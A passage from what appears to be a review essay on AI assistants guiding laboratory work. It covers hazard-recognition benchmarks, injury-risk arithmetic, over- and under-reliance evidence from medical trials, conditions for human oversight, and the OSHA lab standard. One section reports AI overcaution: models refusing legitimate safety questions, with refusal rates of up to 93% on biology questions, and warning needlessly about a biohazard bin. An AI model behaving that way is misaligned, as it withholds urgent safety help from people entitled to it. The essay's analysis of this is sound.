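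Sun and colleagues also found that the models focused on opaque, high-contrast objects and gave too little attention to transparent glassware. Sharper images and close-up views from cameras on the robot's wrists helped. A headset has no wrist camera, but its wearer can lean in to get a closer view. The study tested plans for a robot, so it doesn't show how well the same models would advise a person, who could correct a misreading.

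*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) separates seeing a hazard from knowing that it is dangerous. The study turned scenarios from LabSafety Bench into 1,207 computer-generated pictures, each paired with a written list of the objects, their condition and their positions. The models had to decide whether the scene contained an actual safety failure, such as a spill or missing eye protection.

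Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.94 when given the written list and 0.62 when given only the picture. Gemini 3 Pro had 0.96 with the list and 0.86 with the picture. Both models evidently could recognise most of the dangers from a written description of the scene, but they often failed to identify what the image showed.

The difference between the two models is less trustworthy, because Chakraborty and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to reject pictures that didn't match their descriptions. This probably removed some pictures that Gemini itself found hard to interpret. They also discarded scenarios whose hazards could not be recognised from a single image, so the test would not include, for example, a tube that has been in the wrong freezer since yesterday.

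Chakraborty and colleagues improved small models' performance by training them to write out the objects in a scene and their relationships before judging the scene. On 21 real photographs from the web, one small Qwen model recognised only one of the 13 hazardous scenes before training. After training, it recognised seven and raised no false alarms on the eight safe scenes. This is encouraging, but the set is tiny and most of the photographs showed a single obvious violation.

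The strongest models in both picture studies date from late 2025, and their developers have since released better ones. These might well do better with pictures, but they still couldn't tell hydrofluoric acid from water by sight.

### From a test score to an injury

A model that misses 30% of the hazards in a test will not injure 30% of its users. Several other things have to go wrong as well. The expected number of injuries is roughly:

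n × m × u × h

Here n is the number of hazardous steps people carry out, and m is the share of those steps for which the AI fails to mention the hazard. u is the share of these unmentioned hazards that no one, including the experimenter, notices, and h is the chance that an unnoticed hazard injures someone.

A benchmark measures only roughly how often the AI misses hazards. It leaves out the safety officers, fume hoods and trained colleagues that make people less likely to overlook those hazards and make overlooked hazards less likely to cause injury. Suppose people carry out 10,000 hazardous steps, the AI misses 30% of the hazards, and an unnoticed hazard causes an injury one time in 1,000. In a well-run laboratory where people overlook only 5% of what the AI misses, the expected number of injuries is 0.15. For beginners working alone who overlook 80%, it is 2.4, or 16 times as many with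 the same AI and the same benchmark score.

Without AI, the same people would have 0.5 injuries in the well-run laboratory and 8 when working alone, because nothing would warn them about any of the hazards. So even an AI that misses 30% of hazards could prevent most injuries, and it would help most where people have the least supervision.

That conclusion assumes that people remain as alert as before. If experimenters take the AI's silence as a sign that a step is safe, u rises. In the well-run laboratory, the benefit disappears once people overlook about 17% of what the AI misses instead of 5%. The formula also leaves out false safety information, which can create new dangers. No benchmark measures how much people's alertness changes, so nobody can convert a hazard score into a number of injuries.

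Real conversations may also produce a higher m than the test does. Benchmark scenarios usually include the detail that makes a step dangerous, since the question would have no answer without it, but an experimenter may leave it out because they don't know it matters. Someone who asks "Where do I pour waste nitric acid?" may not mention that the bottle in front of them already contains solvent. A good assistant would ask what is in the bottle, but neither a multiple-choice question nor a complete scenario tests whether it would.

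Most benchmarks grade only the AI's first reply, but a user can ask a follow-up question, send a photograph or say "Are you sure?" An experimenter who already suspects a danger may therefore do better than the score suggests, while the score may be too optimistic for one who suspects nothing.

### Why a lack of accident reports means little

Zhou and colleagues cite real laboratory accidents to explain why safety matters, but AI played no part in them. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Chakraborty and colleagues describe an injury or near miss caused by AI advice. The case for concern therefore rests on test results and on reasoning about how laboratories work, rather than on documented harm.

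A lack of accident reports that mention AI is only weak evidence that its advice is safe. An accident report normally records the immediate cause, such as a capped waste bottle or an unbalanced rotor. Unless the form asks about AI, the investigator may never learn that the experimenter had consulted a chatbot. Missing warnings are especially hard to trace because the experimenter has no wrong instruction to remember. Near misses are even less likely to reach a public report, and people who fear blame have a reason to keep quiet.

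Live guidance is also too new to have much of a safety record. If a laboratory uses a headset for n sessions without an injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 sessions, that is about 1 in 100, which would be alarming for ordinary bench work. A pilot of this size therefore can't show that the headset is safe.

The same problem hides the benefits of AI guidance. If an assistant reminds someone to balance a rotor, the centrifuge runs normally and nobody files a report. Counting accidents that involved AI would therefore make guidance look worse than it is.

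### Needless refusals and too many warnings

An AI can also be too cautious. Developers train models to refuse requests that could help someone make a weapon or poison, but many ordinary safety questions mention the same substances. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models separately on safety knowledge they should share and harmful requests they should refuse. The paper's conference page gives first aid after a chemical spill as an example of knowledge to share.

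The full collection contains about 250,000 questions from seven fields, including chemistry, biology, engineering and medicine. Zhu and colleagues drew 3,000 at random for each of five test runs. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on safety knowledge, at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67% and GPT-5.2 66%. Refusals varied much more:

| Model | Legitimate questions refused | Legitimate biology questions refused | Harmful requests refused |
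|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 93% | 59% |
| Grok-4.1-reasoning | 43% | 89% | 65% |

Only 1,300 of the roughly 97,000 biology questions about safety knowledge concern laboratory safety, so the biology figures don't mean that Claude refused nine out of ten laboratory questions. Many of the other questions ask about toxic proteins or the genes of dangerous microbes, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that models have learned to refuse when they see such terms. The refusal rate and the accuracy score also can't describe the same set of answers, because Claude couldn't have scored 42% in biology if it had refused 93% of the questions. The table is better evidence of large differences between models than of how any one of them would respond to a biologist who asked about a spill.

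For that biologist, a refusal can be a safety failure. Someone with hydrofluoric acid on their skin needs to rinse it with water, apply calcium gluconate gel and get emergency medical care, even if nothing hurts yet. A model that refuses because the question mentions a toxic chemical withholds that information when it is most urgent. In less urgent cases, the experimenter still has the work to do and will probably look elsewhere. A safety officer would be a good alternative, but an anonymous forum or a less careful model might supply the procedure without any of the precautions.

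Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, cites an earlier comparison of 32 models that found a strong correlation between the two. But results from Zhu and colleagues suggest the trade-off isn't fixed. Gemini 3 Pro refused about as many harmful requests as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made little more than half as many needless refusals. *BioTIER* also describes research in which further training reduced needless refusals without making models less safe.

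However, training can also make a model less accurate. When Zhu and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B on their own safety examples, its accuracy rose from 56% to 84% on chemistry questions but fell from 65% to 45% on biology questions. The researchers attribute such declines to excessive refusals by models that had not learned to distinguish requests for safety knowledge from dangerous requests.

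An assistant that answers every question can also be too cautious if it warns about everything. Chakraborty and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Pro treated a scene as hazardous merely because it contained a biohazard waste bin. The bin is meant to make the laboratory safer and is a problem only if people use or store it improperly. A headset that made this mistake would warn wearers whenever they walked past the bin, and they might soon stop reading the warnings.

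Long lists of correct warnings cause a similar problem. If every answer begins with gloves, goggles and ventilation, regular users will learn to skip the opening lines, even when they contain a new warning. In centrifuge instructions, one sentence about balancing the rotor, placed right before the step to press start, would probably do more good than ten general precautions at the top. The general precautions could go in a separate note for beginners.

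Zhu and colleagues suggest that models should answer legitimate questions about dangerous substances and include the relevant precautions, instead of refusing. They acknowledge that there is no established way to grade such answers. A useful grading scheme would have to penalise omitting a grave hazard much more than omitting a minor one. It would also have to deduct points for each warning that doesn't apply, because otherwise a model could improve its score by listing every possible hazard.

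## Over-reliance on the AI's instructions

Over-reliance means acting on wrong AI advice when a feasible check would have revealed the error. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice. Most of the experiments described here come from medicine, where researchers gave physicians wrong advice and counted how many followed it.

### Trust, bias, complacency and loss of skill

Over-reliance is a behavior, so it can occur without an attitude of trust. An experimenter who distrusts a chatbot may still follow it because the samples are warming on the bench. Zhou and colleagues cite a survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame in which more than 30% rated their trust in language models' suggestions at 3 or more out of 5, and more than 10% regularly used the models to design experiments. These figures don't measure how often anyone acted on a wrong suggestion.

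Automation bias means favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence, as when an experimenter sees that the liquid above a pellet is still cloudy but pours it away because the headset displays a message that the spin has worked. Complacency means no longer monitoring, so a complacent experimenter wouldn't have looked at the liquid. An experimenter who has lost the skill of judging the liquid would look but no longer know what cloudiness means. All three problems can lead to over-reliance, but a reminder to look would help only the complacent experimenter.

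*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey traced both automation bias and complacency to how people divide their attention. If they are right, both are likely in bench work, because the experimenter's eyes and hands are already busy.

### Three hard cases

Following an AI's wrong instruction is over-reliance only if the user could feasibly have checked it. Suppose a chatbot tells a beginner to add 10 microlitres of a reagent, and the wrong volume ruins the sample. If the beginner had no other protocol and nobody to ask, the fault lies with whoever left them alone with the AI. Even with internet access, a beginner may not know which of forty values to look up. A check should therefore count as feasible only if this person could have thought of it and carried it out in the time available. By that standard, it is unclear how much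 of the trouble with DNA components in the Active Site trial was over-reliance.

An expert who has seen forty correct warnings in a row from the AI may obey the forty-first without thinking. The expert has some reason to trust it. If every warning has the same independent chance of being wrong, forty correct ones rule out an error rate above about 7% at 95% confidence. Obeying is over-reliance only if the warning is wrong and a glance at the tube would have shown it. However, this record is evidence only of how rarely the AI raises false alarms, not of how rarely it misses errors, so an expert who stops watching for mistakes because of it has become complacent.

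In the third case, a chatbot recommends 3,000 rpm, and a careful user searches the web and finds a protocol with the same speed. But the chatbot took its number from that protocol, which was written for a different rotor. If the user could easily have consulted the manual for their own rotor, this counts as over-reliance, even though they did more than many people would. The definition depends on whether a working check was available, not on how hard the user tried or whether they are to blame.

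### Why both rates matter

Suppose the AI's advice is right 90 times in 100, and the experimenter working alone is right 70 times. If their mistakes are unrelated, 100 decisions divide as follows:

| | Experimenter right alone | Experimenter wrong alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 63 | 27 |
| AI wrong | 7 | 3 |

Always following the AI gives 90 correct decisions, and always ignoring it gives 70. An experimenter who could tell who was right in every disagreement would reach 97. For anyone in between, the number of correct decisions is:

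63 + 27a + 7r

Here a is the share of correct advice that the experimenter accepts when they would otherwise have been wrong, and r is the share of wrong advice that they reject when they would otherwise have been right. Even someone who rejects all seven wrong instructions has to accept at least 20 of the 27 correct ones to do as well as someone who always obeys. An experimenter who can't judge the advice that well does best on average by always following it.

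We can't tell from the total number of correct decisions alone what is going wrong. One experimenter might accept 17 of the 27 correct instructions and reject none of the seven wrong ones, while another might accept only 10 but reject all seven. Both make 80 correct decisions. A course on AI's mistakes might help the first experimenter, but it could easily make the second one's decisions worse.

The calculation overestimates the experimenter's ability to correct the AI, because people and AI probably find some of the same problems difficult. If the AI were wrong only where the experimenter was also wrong, the experimenter could never correct it.

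### When the best average is a bad policy

An experimenter who always follows the AI carries out all ten wrong instructions. The average doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Ignoring the AI leads to 30 mistakes instead of 10, so it is better only if the AI's mistakes are, on average, more than three times as harmful as the experimenter's own. This is possible, since people tend to go slowly when they are unsure of their own answer, while a confident instruction gives them no reason to slow down.

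Usually the experimenter can also check. If a check reliably exposes a wrong instruction, it is worthwhile when:

probability that the advice is wrong × loss if it is wrong > cost of the check

If an AI's advice is wrong one time in ten, a ten-minute check saves time on average when a mistake would waste more than 100 minutes. Few people would check advice on how to label a rack of tubes. But one neuroscientist whom Hou and colleagues interviewed spends about six months acquiring and training rats, and about three months building devices to implant in their brains. The surgery can take eight to 16 hours. If bad advice could destroy six months of full-time work, or roughly 1,000 hours, the expected loss would be ten hours even if the AI were right 99 times in 100.

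It also matters whether the experimenter can undo the action. Obeying a false warning to pause before pouring wastes a few seconds, but obeying a wrong instruction to pour away the liquid may ruin the whole experiment by losing the sample. An experimenter could sensibly follow nearly all of an AI's advice and still check the few steps that can't be reversed.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

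In the summer of 2025, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult conventional reference material and suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Half received error-free suggestions, while the other half received suggestions that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

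*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average with error-free ChatGPT suggestions and 73.3% when the suggestions for three cases contained errors. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, the loss on them was about twice as large. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

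This is good evidence of over-reliance, because the physicians could have checked other sources. It doesn't show that a flawed assistant is worse than none, since no group worked without AI. Cues about the AI's accuracy can reduce the effect. They raised scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a similar trial with 72 physicians.

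An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises the design, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms and the AI's suggested rating was deliberately wrong for 12 of them. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience evidently helped, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong.

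People may defer to bad advice whether it comes from a person or a machine. The same paper describes an experiment in which Gaube and colleagues gave physicians advice written entirely by humans, but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it carried. A laboratory might therefore have much the same problem if its experimenters took instructions from an overconfident senior colleague instead of a chatbot.

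### When the errors are the AI's own

Researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice know exactly which advice is wrong, but the advice can then be wrong far more often than a real system's would be. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by using mistakes that their system, CORA, made on its own. CORA answers questions about skin disease and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks.

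Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited passages supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

The researchers also reported both rates in the formula above. The physicians adopted CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and it was wrong, so they were using some judgement. But the published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. If the physicians had always followed it, they would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved.

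Under-reliance explains the difference, and it was a larger problem than harmful deference. In 31 cases, the physicians answered correctly although CORA was wrong. But in 61 cases they failed to adopt CORA's correct answer, and in six more they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given.

Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when they thought CORA's citations supported its wrong one. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can cover the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question. In a laboratory, a chatbot might cite a genuine protocol for the right enzyme but the wrong version of the kit.

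These last numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians may have judged the citations supportive because they already found the answer persuasive. Still, the difference is large enough that a laboratory shouldn't assume citing sources will make people more critical.

Other studies of real AI errors look more reassuring, partly because they report how often people were misled as a share of all decisions, including those where the AI was right. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which wrong AI advice led pathologists into error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so pathologists followed its mistakes about one time in ten. Similarly, physicians gave up a correct answer for a wrong one from CORA in 2.3% of all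 decisions, but in 35% of those where they had been right and CORA was wrong. A laboratory can use the first percentage to estimate roughly how much harm to expect from that system, and the second to judge how well people resist bad advice.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples and changed their judgement to agree with the AI 67 times. In 38 of those cases, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

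Under-reliance can also contribute to a study finding no benefit from AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Some of the physicians probably ignored good advice, and others may have asked questions that didn't elicit it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a newer trial, by Everett and colleagues, AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians working with AI still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

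### What happens to skill when the AI is gone

Colonoscopy is probably the closest medical parallel to live guidance. A physician steers a camera through the bowel by hand while software analyzes the video and marks possible growths on the screen. Physicians look especially for adenomas, which can turn into cancer, and the share of examinations in which they find at least one is a standard measure of quality.

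In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI software in late 2021. Once the software was in place, the date of an examination determined whether it used AI. The 19 physicians had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations without AI, the physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

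Critics have offered other explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so physicians may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that physicians averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the researchers had no record of how long physicians spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect what they found.

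Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge much of this. Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, so the patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could have lowered both rates, as could a real decline in skill that the software only partly offset.

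A Norwegian trial tested what happens after physicians stop using AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 physicians through 5,013 examinations before, during and after its use. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
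|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group showed a detectable loss of skill. The inexperienced physicians clearly did better with the software, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their later results without it were almost the same as at the start, so they showed no measurable lasting improvement. However, several of them performed only a few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained more than a year of ordinary experience by then, which could have hidden a small loss.

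The two studies may be compatible, because the Polish physicians were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once physicians stop using the software. If so, the Polish result would be closer to complacency than to loss of skill. An experimenter who wears a headset at one bench but has to leave it outside the cleanroom is in the Polish physicians' position, and may be at more risk than someone who uses a headset only during training.

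### From the clinic to the bench

None of these findings about wrong advice and lost skill comes from a laboratory. Many of the participants answered questions about written cases or images, with no patient to harm. An experimenter who follows a bad instruction may lose their own samples, so they have good reason to be careful. Bench work can also reveal a mistake before the experiment ends, for instance when a pellet fails to form. Both differences could make over-reliance less common in laboratories.

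Other differences could make deference more common. The physicians had medical training, and those who used CORA committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A beginner with a headset usually receives the instruction first and may have no opinion to compare it with. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own judgement. The CORA result may therefore understate how readily people follow live guidance.

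An experimenter at the bench also tends to have a harder time checking the AI's advice than a physician at a screen, who can open a textbook in another window. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites earlier research in which automation bias grew as advice became more complicated to verify.

Over-reliance very probably happens in laboratories too, since it affects trained professionals in several kinds of medical work. The percentages measured in medical studies are much less likely to apply there, because they vary from study to study with the task, how often the AI was wrong and what else people could consult.

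### Scientists who keep AI away from the experiment

Interviews by Hou and colleagues suggest that some scientists rely on AI too little. Of the 12 interviewees, five used AI every day, four sporadically and three hardly at all. Their most common reason for not using AI in physical work was the potential consequences of a mistake. One nuclear-fusion scientist, who may get only ten opportunities to make a measurement, said that colleagues were "much more comfortable trusting another person" with such data.

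Some participants did use AI for physical tasks when less was at stake. A primate researcher in the Republic of Congo asked ChatGPT which tool and blade to use on acrylic. A psychologist used it to work through possible causes of a graphics card fault that had nearly made them cancel a day of experiments. Bad advice could have wasted time or materials, but it wouldn't have destroyed months of work. Weighing the effort of checking the AI's advice against the harm a mistake could do would lead to roughly this pattern of use.

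Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so a scientist who avoids AI isn't necessarily under-relying on it. The interviews don't record what an AI would have advised during the surgery or the fusion measurement, so nobody can tell whether the scientists missed anything useful. Some also had no choice, such as a neuroscientist who can't bring a phone or laptop into the experiment room because wireless signals may interfere with his electrodes.

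Still, the participants described human mistakes that an AI monitor might have caught. A biochemist's labmate left an incubator door open, which ended an experiment and delayed the work for weeks. A neuroscientist said that people often forget to turn on a recording system and so collect no data. Eight of the 12 leaned towards assistance that waits for a question, but six wanted the AI to step in when a mistake was imminent. If a reliable monitor were available, refusing it because chatbots sometimes invent facts would probably be a harmful form of under-reliance.

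Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how many people avoid AI, though they can show why people do. Most of the participants were early in their careers, and all worked in the United States, Britain or Switzerland. Hou and colleagues think their volunteers were probably more open to AI than other scientists, so avoidance may be more common than the interviews suggest. They also relied on participants' accounts of their work instead of watching it. Opinions may also change with use. In the Active Site trial, people with chatbots came to find them less helpful. To measure under-reliance, researchers would have to record what an AI advised at each step of real experiments, including the steps where the scientist ignored it, and then check whether the advice or the scientist's decision was correct.

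## What a person needs in order to oversee the AI

Telling experimenters to think critically about AI advice achieves little if they have no way of catching its mistakes. A person's oversight of an AI assistant is effective only if they can recognise a wrong instruction and prevent the harm it would cause. This depends on four conditions:

- They can know that the advice is wrong, whether from training, an instrument or a source within reach.
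- They have time to notice before the damage happens.
- They are able to stop the work or depart from the advice.
- They have the authority to do so without penalty.

An experimenter who doesn't know that 3,000 rpm is wrong for the rotor will start the centrifuge, however much time and authority they have. An expert may recognise a wrong volume at a glance, but that doesn't help if the liquid has already left the pipette. Someone who notices in time may still be unable to act, for example if the machine's software rejects any setting that differs from the approved protocol.

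Authority is easy to overlook because it depends on other people. A nuclear-fusion scientist told Hou and colleagues that delays would "affect everyone downstream". In a team like that, a junior member may have the formal right to stop a run but be afraid to use it. Suppose stopping a run costs $200 in materials, and following a wrong instruction costs $5,000. On average, the laboratory gains from stopping whenever the chance that the instruction is wrong exceeds 4%. A technician who expects a reprimand for stopping needlessly but not for obeying the AI will wait until they are much surer that the instruction is wrong. Some people would stop anyway, so authority isn't strictly necessary to prevent a single error, but a laboratory can't rely on its staff to risk a reprimand.

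### Whether the four conditions are enough

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives a slightly different list of conditions, which it treats as both necessary and sufficient. An overseer needs causal power (the ability to influence the system), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Being able to stop is a kind of causal power, and knowing that advice is wrong is a kind of epistemic access. The overseer needs time and authority to use both.

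The four conditions above make oversight possible but don't guarantee it, because they don't include self-control or fitting intentions. An exhausted technician may look at a warning without taking it in, and an experimenter who wants to catch the last train may see the problem and carry on.

Laboratories can partly influence how attentive and motivated an overseer is. Someone who only presses "confirm" forty times a day has little reason to stay alert. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) acknowledges that designers can't keep people with conflicting interests out of the role, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes overseers more likely to have suitable intentions.

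Even an attentive overseer can miss an error that no single piece of advice reveals. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to grade the seriousness of manufacturing incidents. Quality staff approved every grade, and each one looked reasonable. Only a comparison of several months of results showed that incidents at one site always came out as medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the model graded incidents too low, including some high-risk ones.

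A chatbot that always recommends slightly short incubation times could escape notice in the same way, because each recommendation would be within the normal range. Somebody has to compare many recommendations to find such an error, and an experimenter usually sees only the ones they receive.

### Three people, three missing conditions

| | Can know the advice is wrong | Has time | Can stop or depart from it | Has authority |
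|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone at night with a chatbot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technician in smart glasses during a timed etch | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |
| Senior scientist reviewing a protocol the day before | Mostly | Yes | Not once the work starts | Yes |

Whether someone can oversee an AI depends on their circumstances as well as their ability. Suppose a student working alone after hours wants to move human cells to a new dish and asks a chatbot how long to leave them in trypsin, an enzyme that loosens them from the surface. The chatbot recommends 30 minutes. About five is usually enough, and a much longer treatment damages the cells. The student has half an hour to reconsider and can stop at any moment without permission. But 30 minutes sounds ordinary, and a beginner looking through the microscope may not know what cells look like when they are ready. During the day, the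 same student could have asked the person at the next bench.

A technician is dipping a wafer in an etching bath for 30 seconds to thin a layer by 60 nanometres, at two nanometres per second. After 28 seconds, the technician's glasses display an instruction to wait until 45 seconds, because the AI model has mistaken this dip for a longer one. The technician knows the recipe and could lift the wafer out immediately. But if the technician takes 12 seconds to read the message, doubt it, recall the recipe and decide, the bath will have removed 80 nanometres. The delay in sending and analysing video makes such late messages more likely.

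A rule set in advance would help the technician more than further training. The laboratory could decide that the timer set before the dip overrides the headset, or that a technician in doubt lifts the wafer out. A second dip can often finish an etch that was too short, but the technician can't restore material that the bath has removed.

The senior scientist has the whole afternoon, decades of experience and the authority to change any line of the protocol. This is the most favourable position of the three, and the scientist would probably catch the 30-minute trypsin step. But some of the evidence won't exist until the next morning, when the scientist can't intervene without being there. The new bottle of reagent may be more concentrated than the old one, or the cells may come loose sooner than expected. The experimenter can see this but may hesitate to depart from a protocol that a senior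 colleague has signed. Together they meet all four conditions, but neither does alone. Giving the experimenter the scientist's phone number and explicit permission to stop would solve much of this problem.

A rough formula shows why the remedy has to match the missing condition. The chance that a person prevents an error is:

k × t × s × a

Here k is the probability that the person can tell the advice is wrong, and t, s and a are the probabilities that they have time, can stop and have the authority, each given that the earlier conditions hold. If all four are 90%, the person prevents about 66% of errors. If k falls to 20%, as it might for the student, they prevent about 15%. Raising the other three to 100% would increase that only to 20%.

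### Who takes the blame

If the laboratory's policy makes users responsible for checking everything an AI tells them, a student whose cells die has broken the policy. Critics of such arrangements argue that the supplier and the institution both know the AI makes mistakes, and put a person in place to catch them. If that person lacks one of the four conditions, they take the blame for mistakes they could not have caught. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Treating every failure as the user's carelessness also gives everyone else little reason to fix the AI.

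Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, describes the same difficulty in making medicines under good manufacturing practice (GMP). A reviewer often sees only the finished document, without a reliable record of how the model produced it. Whoever signs the document is still accountable for it, because a model can't co-sign. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration issued a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

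Judging reviewers by how many failed protocols they signed can make a good reviewer look careless. Suppose someone reviews 200 protocols in a year, 10 of which contain a serious error, and catches six of those 10. Four failed protocols will have their signature, but the six failures they prevented won't appear in the laboratory's results.

A good reply to this argument is that the person at the bench has evidence no remote system has. Hou and colleagues point out that people who handle fuel capsules for fusion experiments can feel through their tools when a capsule isn't right. Experimenters also hear a rotor rattle, smell a solvent leak, and remember that a colleague refilled a bottle. If they had no responsibility to act on what they notice, the laboratory would lose one of its best protections.

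The two arguments mostly concern different errors. A laboratory can fairly hold an experimenter responsible for ignoring a rattling rotor, but not for failing to recognise an invented incubation time in a protocol that others approved. Other errors fall in between, because a very careful person might have caught them. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can find a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure, and such tests would help in judging these cases. If most trained people in a laboratory miss a planted error, the laboratory can't reasonably blame one of them for missing a real one.

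### Dividing the responsibility

Responsibility should go to whoever can do something about the error. For an AI assistant at the bench, that suggests roughly the following division:

| | What they know or control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter | The sample, the labels, and what the work looks, sounds and feels like | Stopping when something is visibly wrong, and admitting when they can't judge the advice |
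| Supervisor | The experimenter's skill and deadlines | Deciding who may use the AI for which tasks, being reachable, and not punishing reasonable stops |
| Safety officer | Hazards and local rules | Naming the work that needs approval, whatever the AI advises |
| Institution | Purchasing, staffing and opening hours | Testing the system on its own procedures, and not using it to replace supervision |
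| Supplier | The model, its updates and its test results | Publishing missed errors and false alarms, and announcing changes |

The supplier's duty to announce changes matters because an update can invalidate what the institution has learned about the system. Drapeau argues that a reviewer is "AI qualified" only for a particular system, version and use. A technician who has learned when to doubt one version of a headset may be wrong about the next. If the supplier replaces the model without telling anyone, the technician has no reason to be more careful.

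Under this division, each of the five parties can assume that another is checking, so the institution needs to name one person to decide whether a particular procedure is suitable for AI guidance. A supplier's contract doesn't replace that person, and Drapeau notes that vendor documents don't transfer a medicine manufacturer's responsibility to the vendor.

### The US laboratory standard

US employers have duties towards laboratory workers wherever the workers' instructions come from. The main rule is the laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, which the federal workplace safety agency OSHA issued in 1990, but it has no provisions on AI. The standard covers the use of relatively small quantities of hazardous chemicals outside production, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Implementing the OSHA Lab Standard* (2017). It does not cover most quality-control laboratories. OSHA describes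 risks in academic, clinical and industrial laboratories, among others.

The employer has to write and carry out a Chemical Hygiene Plan. UNC Pembroke, a university in North Carolina, describes this as a programme of procedures, equipment, protective gear and work practices that can protect employees from the health effects of the chemicals they use. According to LabCE's *Regulation of Chemical Hazards in the Laboratory*, the plan includes training, exposure monitoring where appropriate, and medical consultation after an exposure. The employer also has to keep exposure within the legal limits for particular substances and tell new staff where to find the plan.

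OSHA requires the employer to appoint a Chemical Hygiene Officer, an employee qualified by training or experience to provide technical guidance on the Chemical Hygiene Plan. A chatbot can't fill this role because it is not an employee. The plan must also list the operations that need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could add AI-written procedures involving hazardous chemicals to that list without any change in the law.

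However, the standard protects people from chemicals, so it doesn't cover experimental failures such as cells dying after 30 minutes in trypsin. It also protects only employees, and a student who isn't paid for the work may not count as one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

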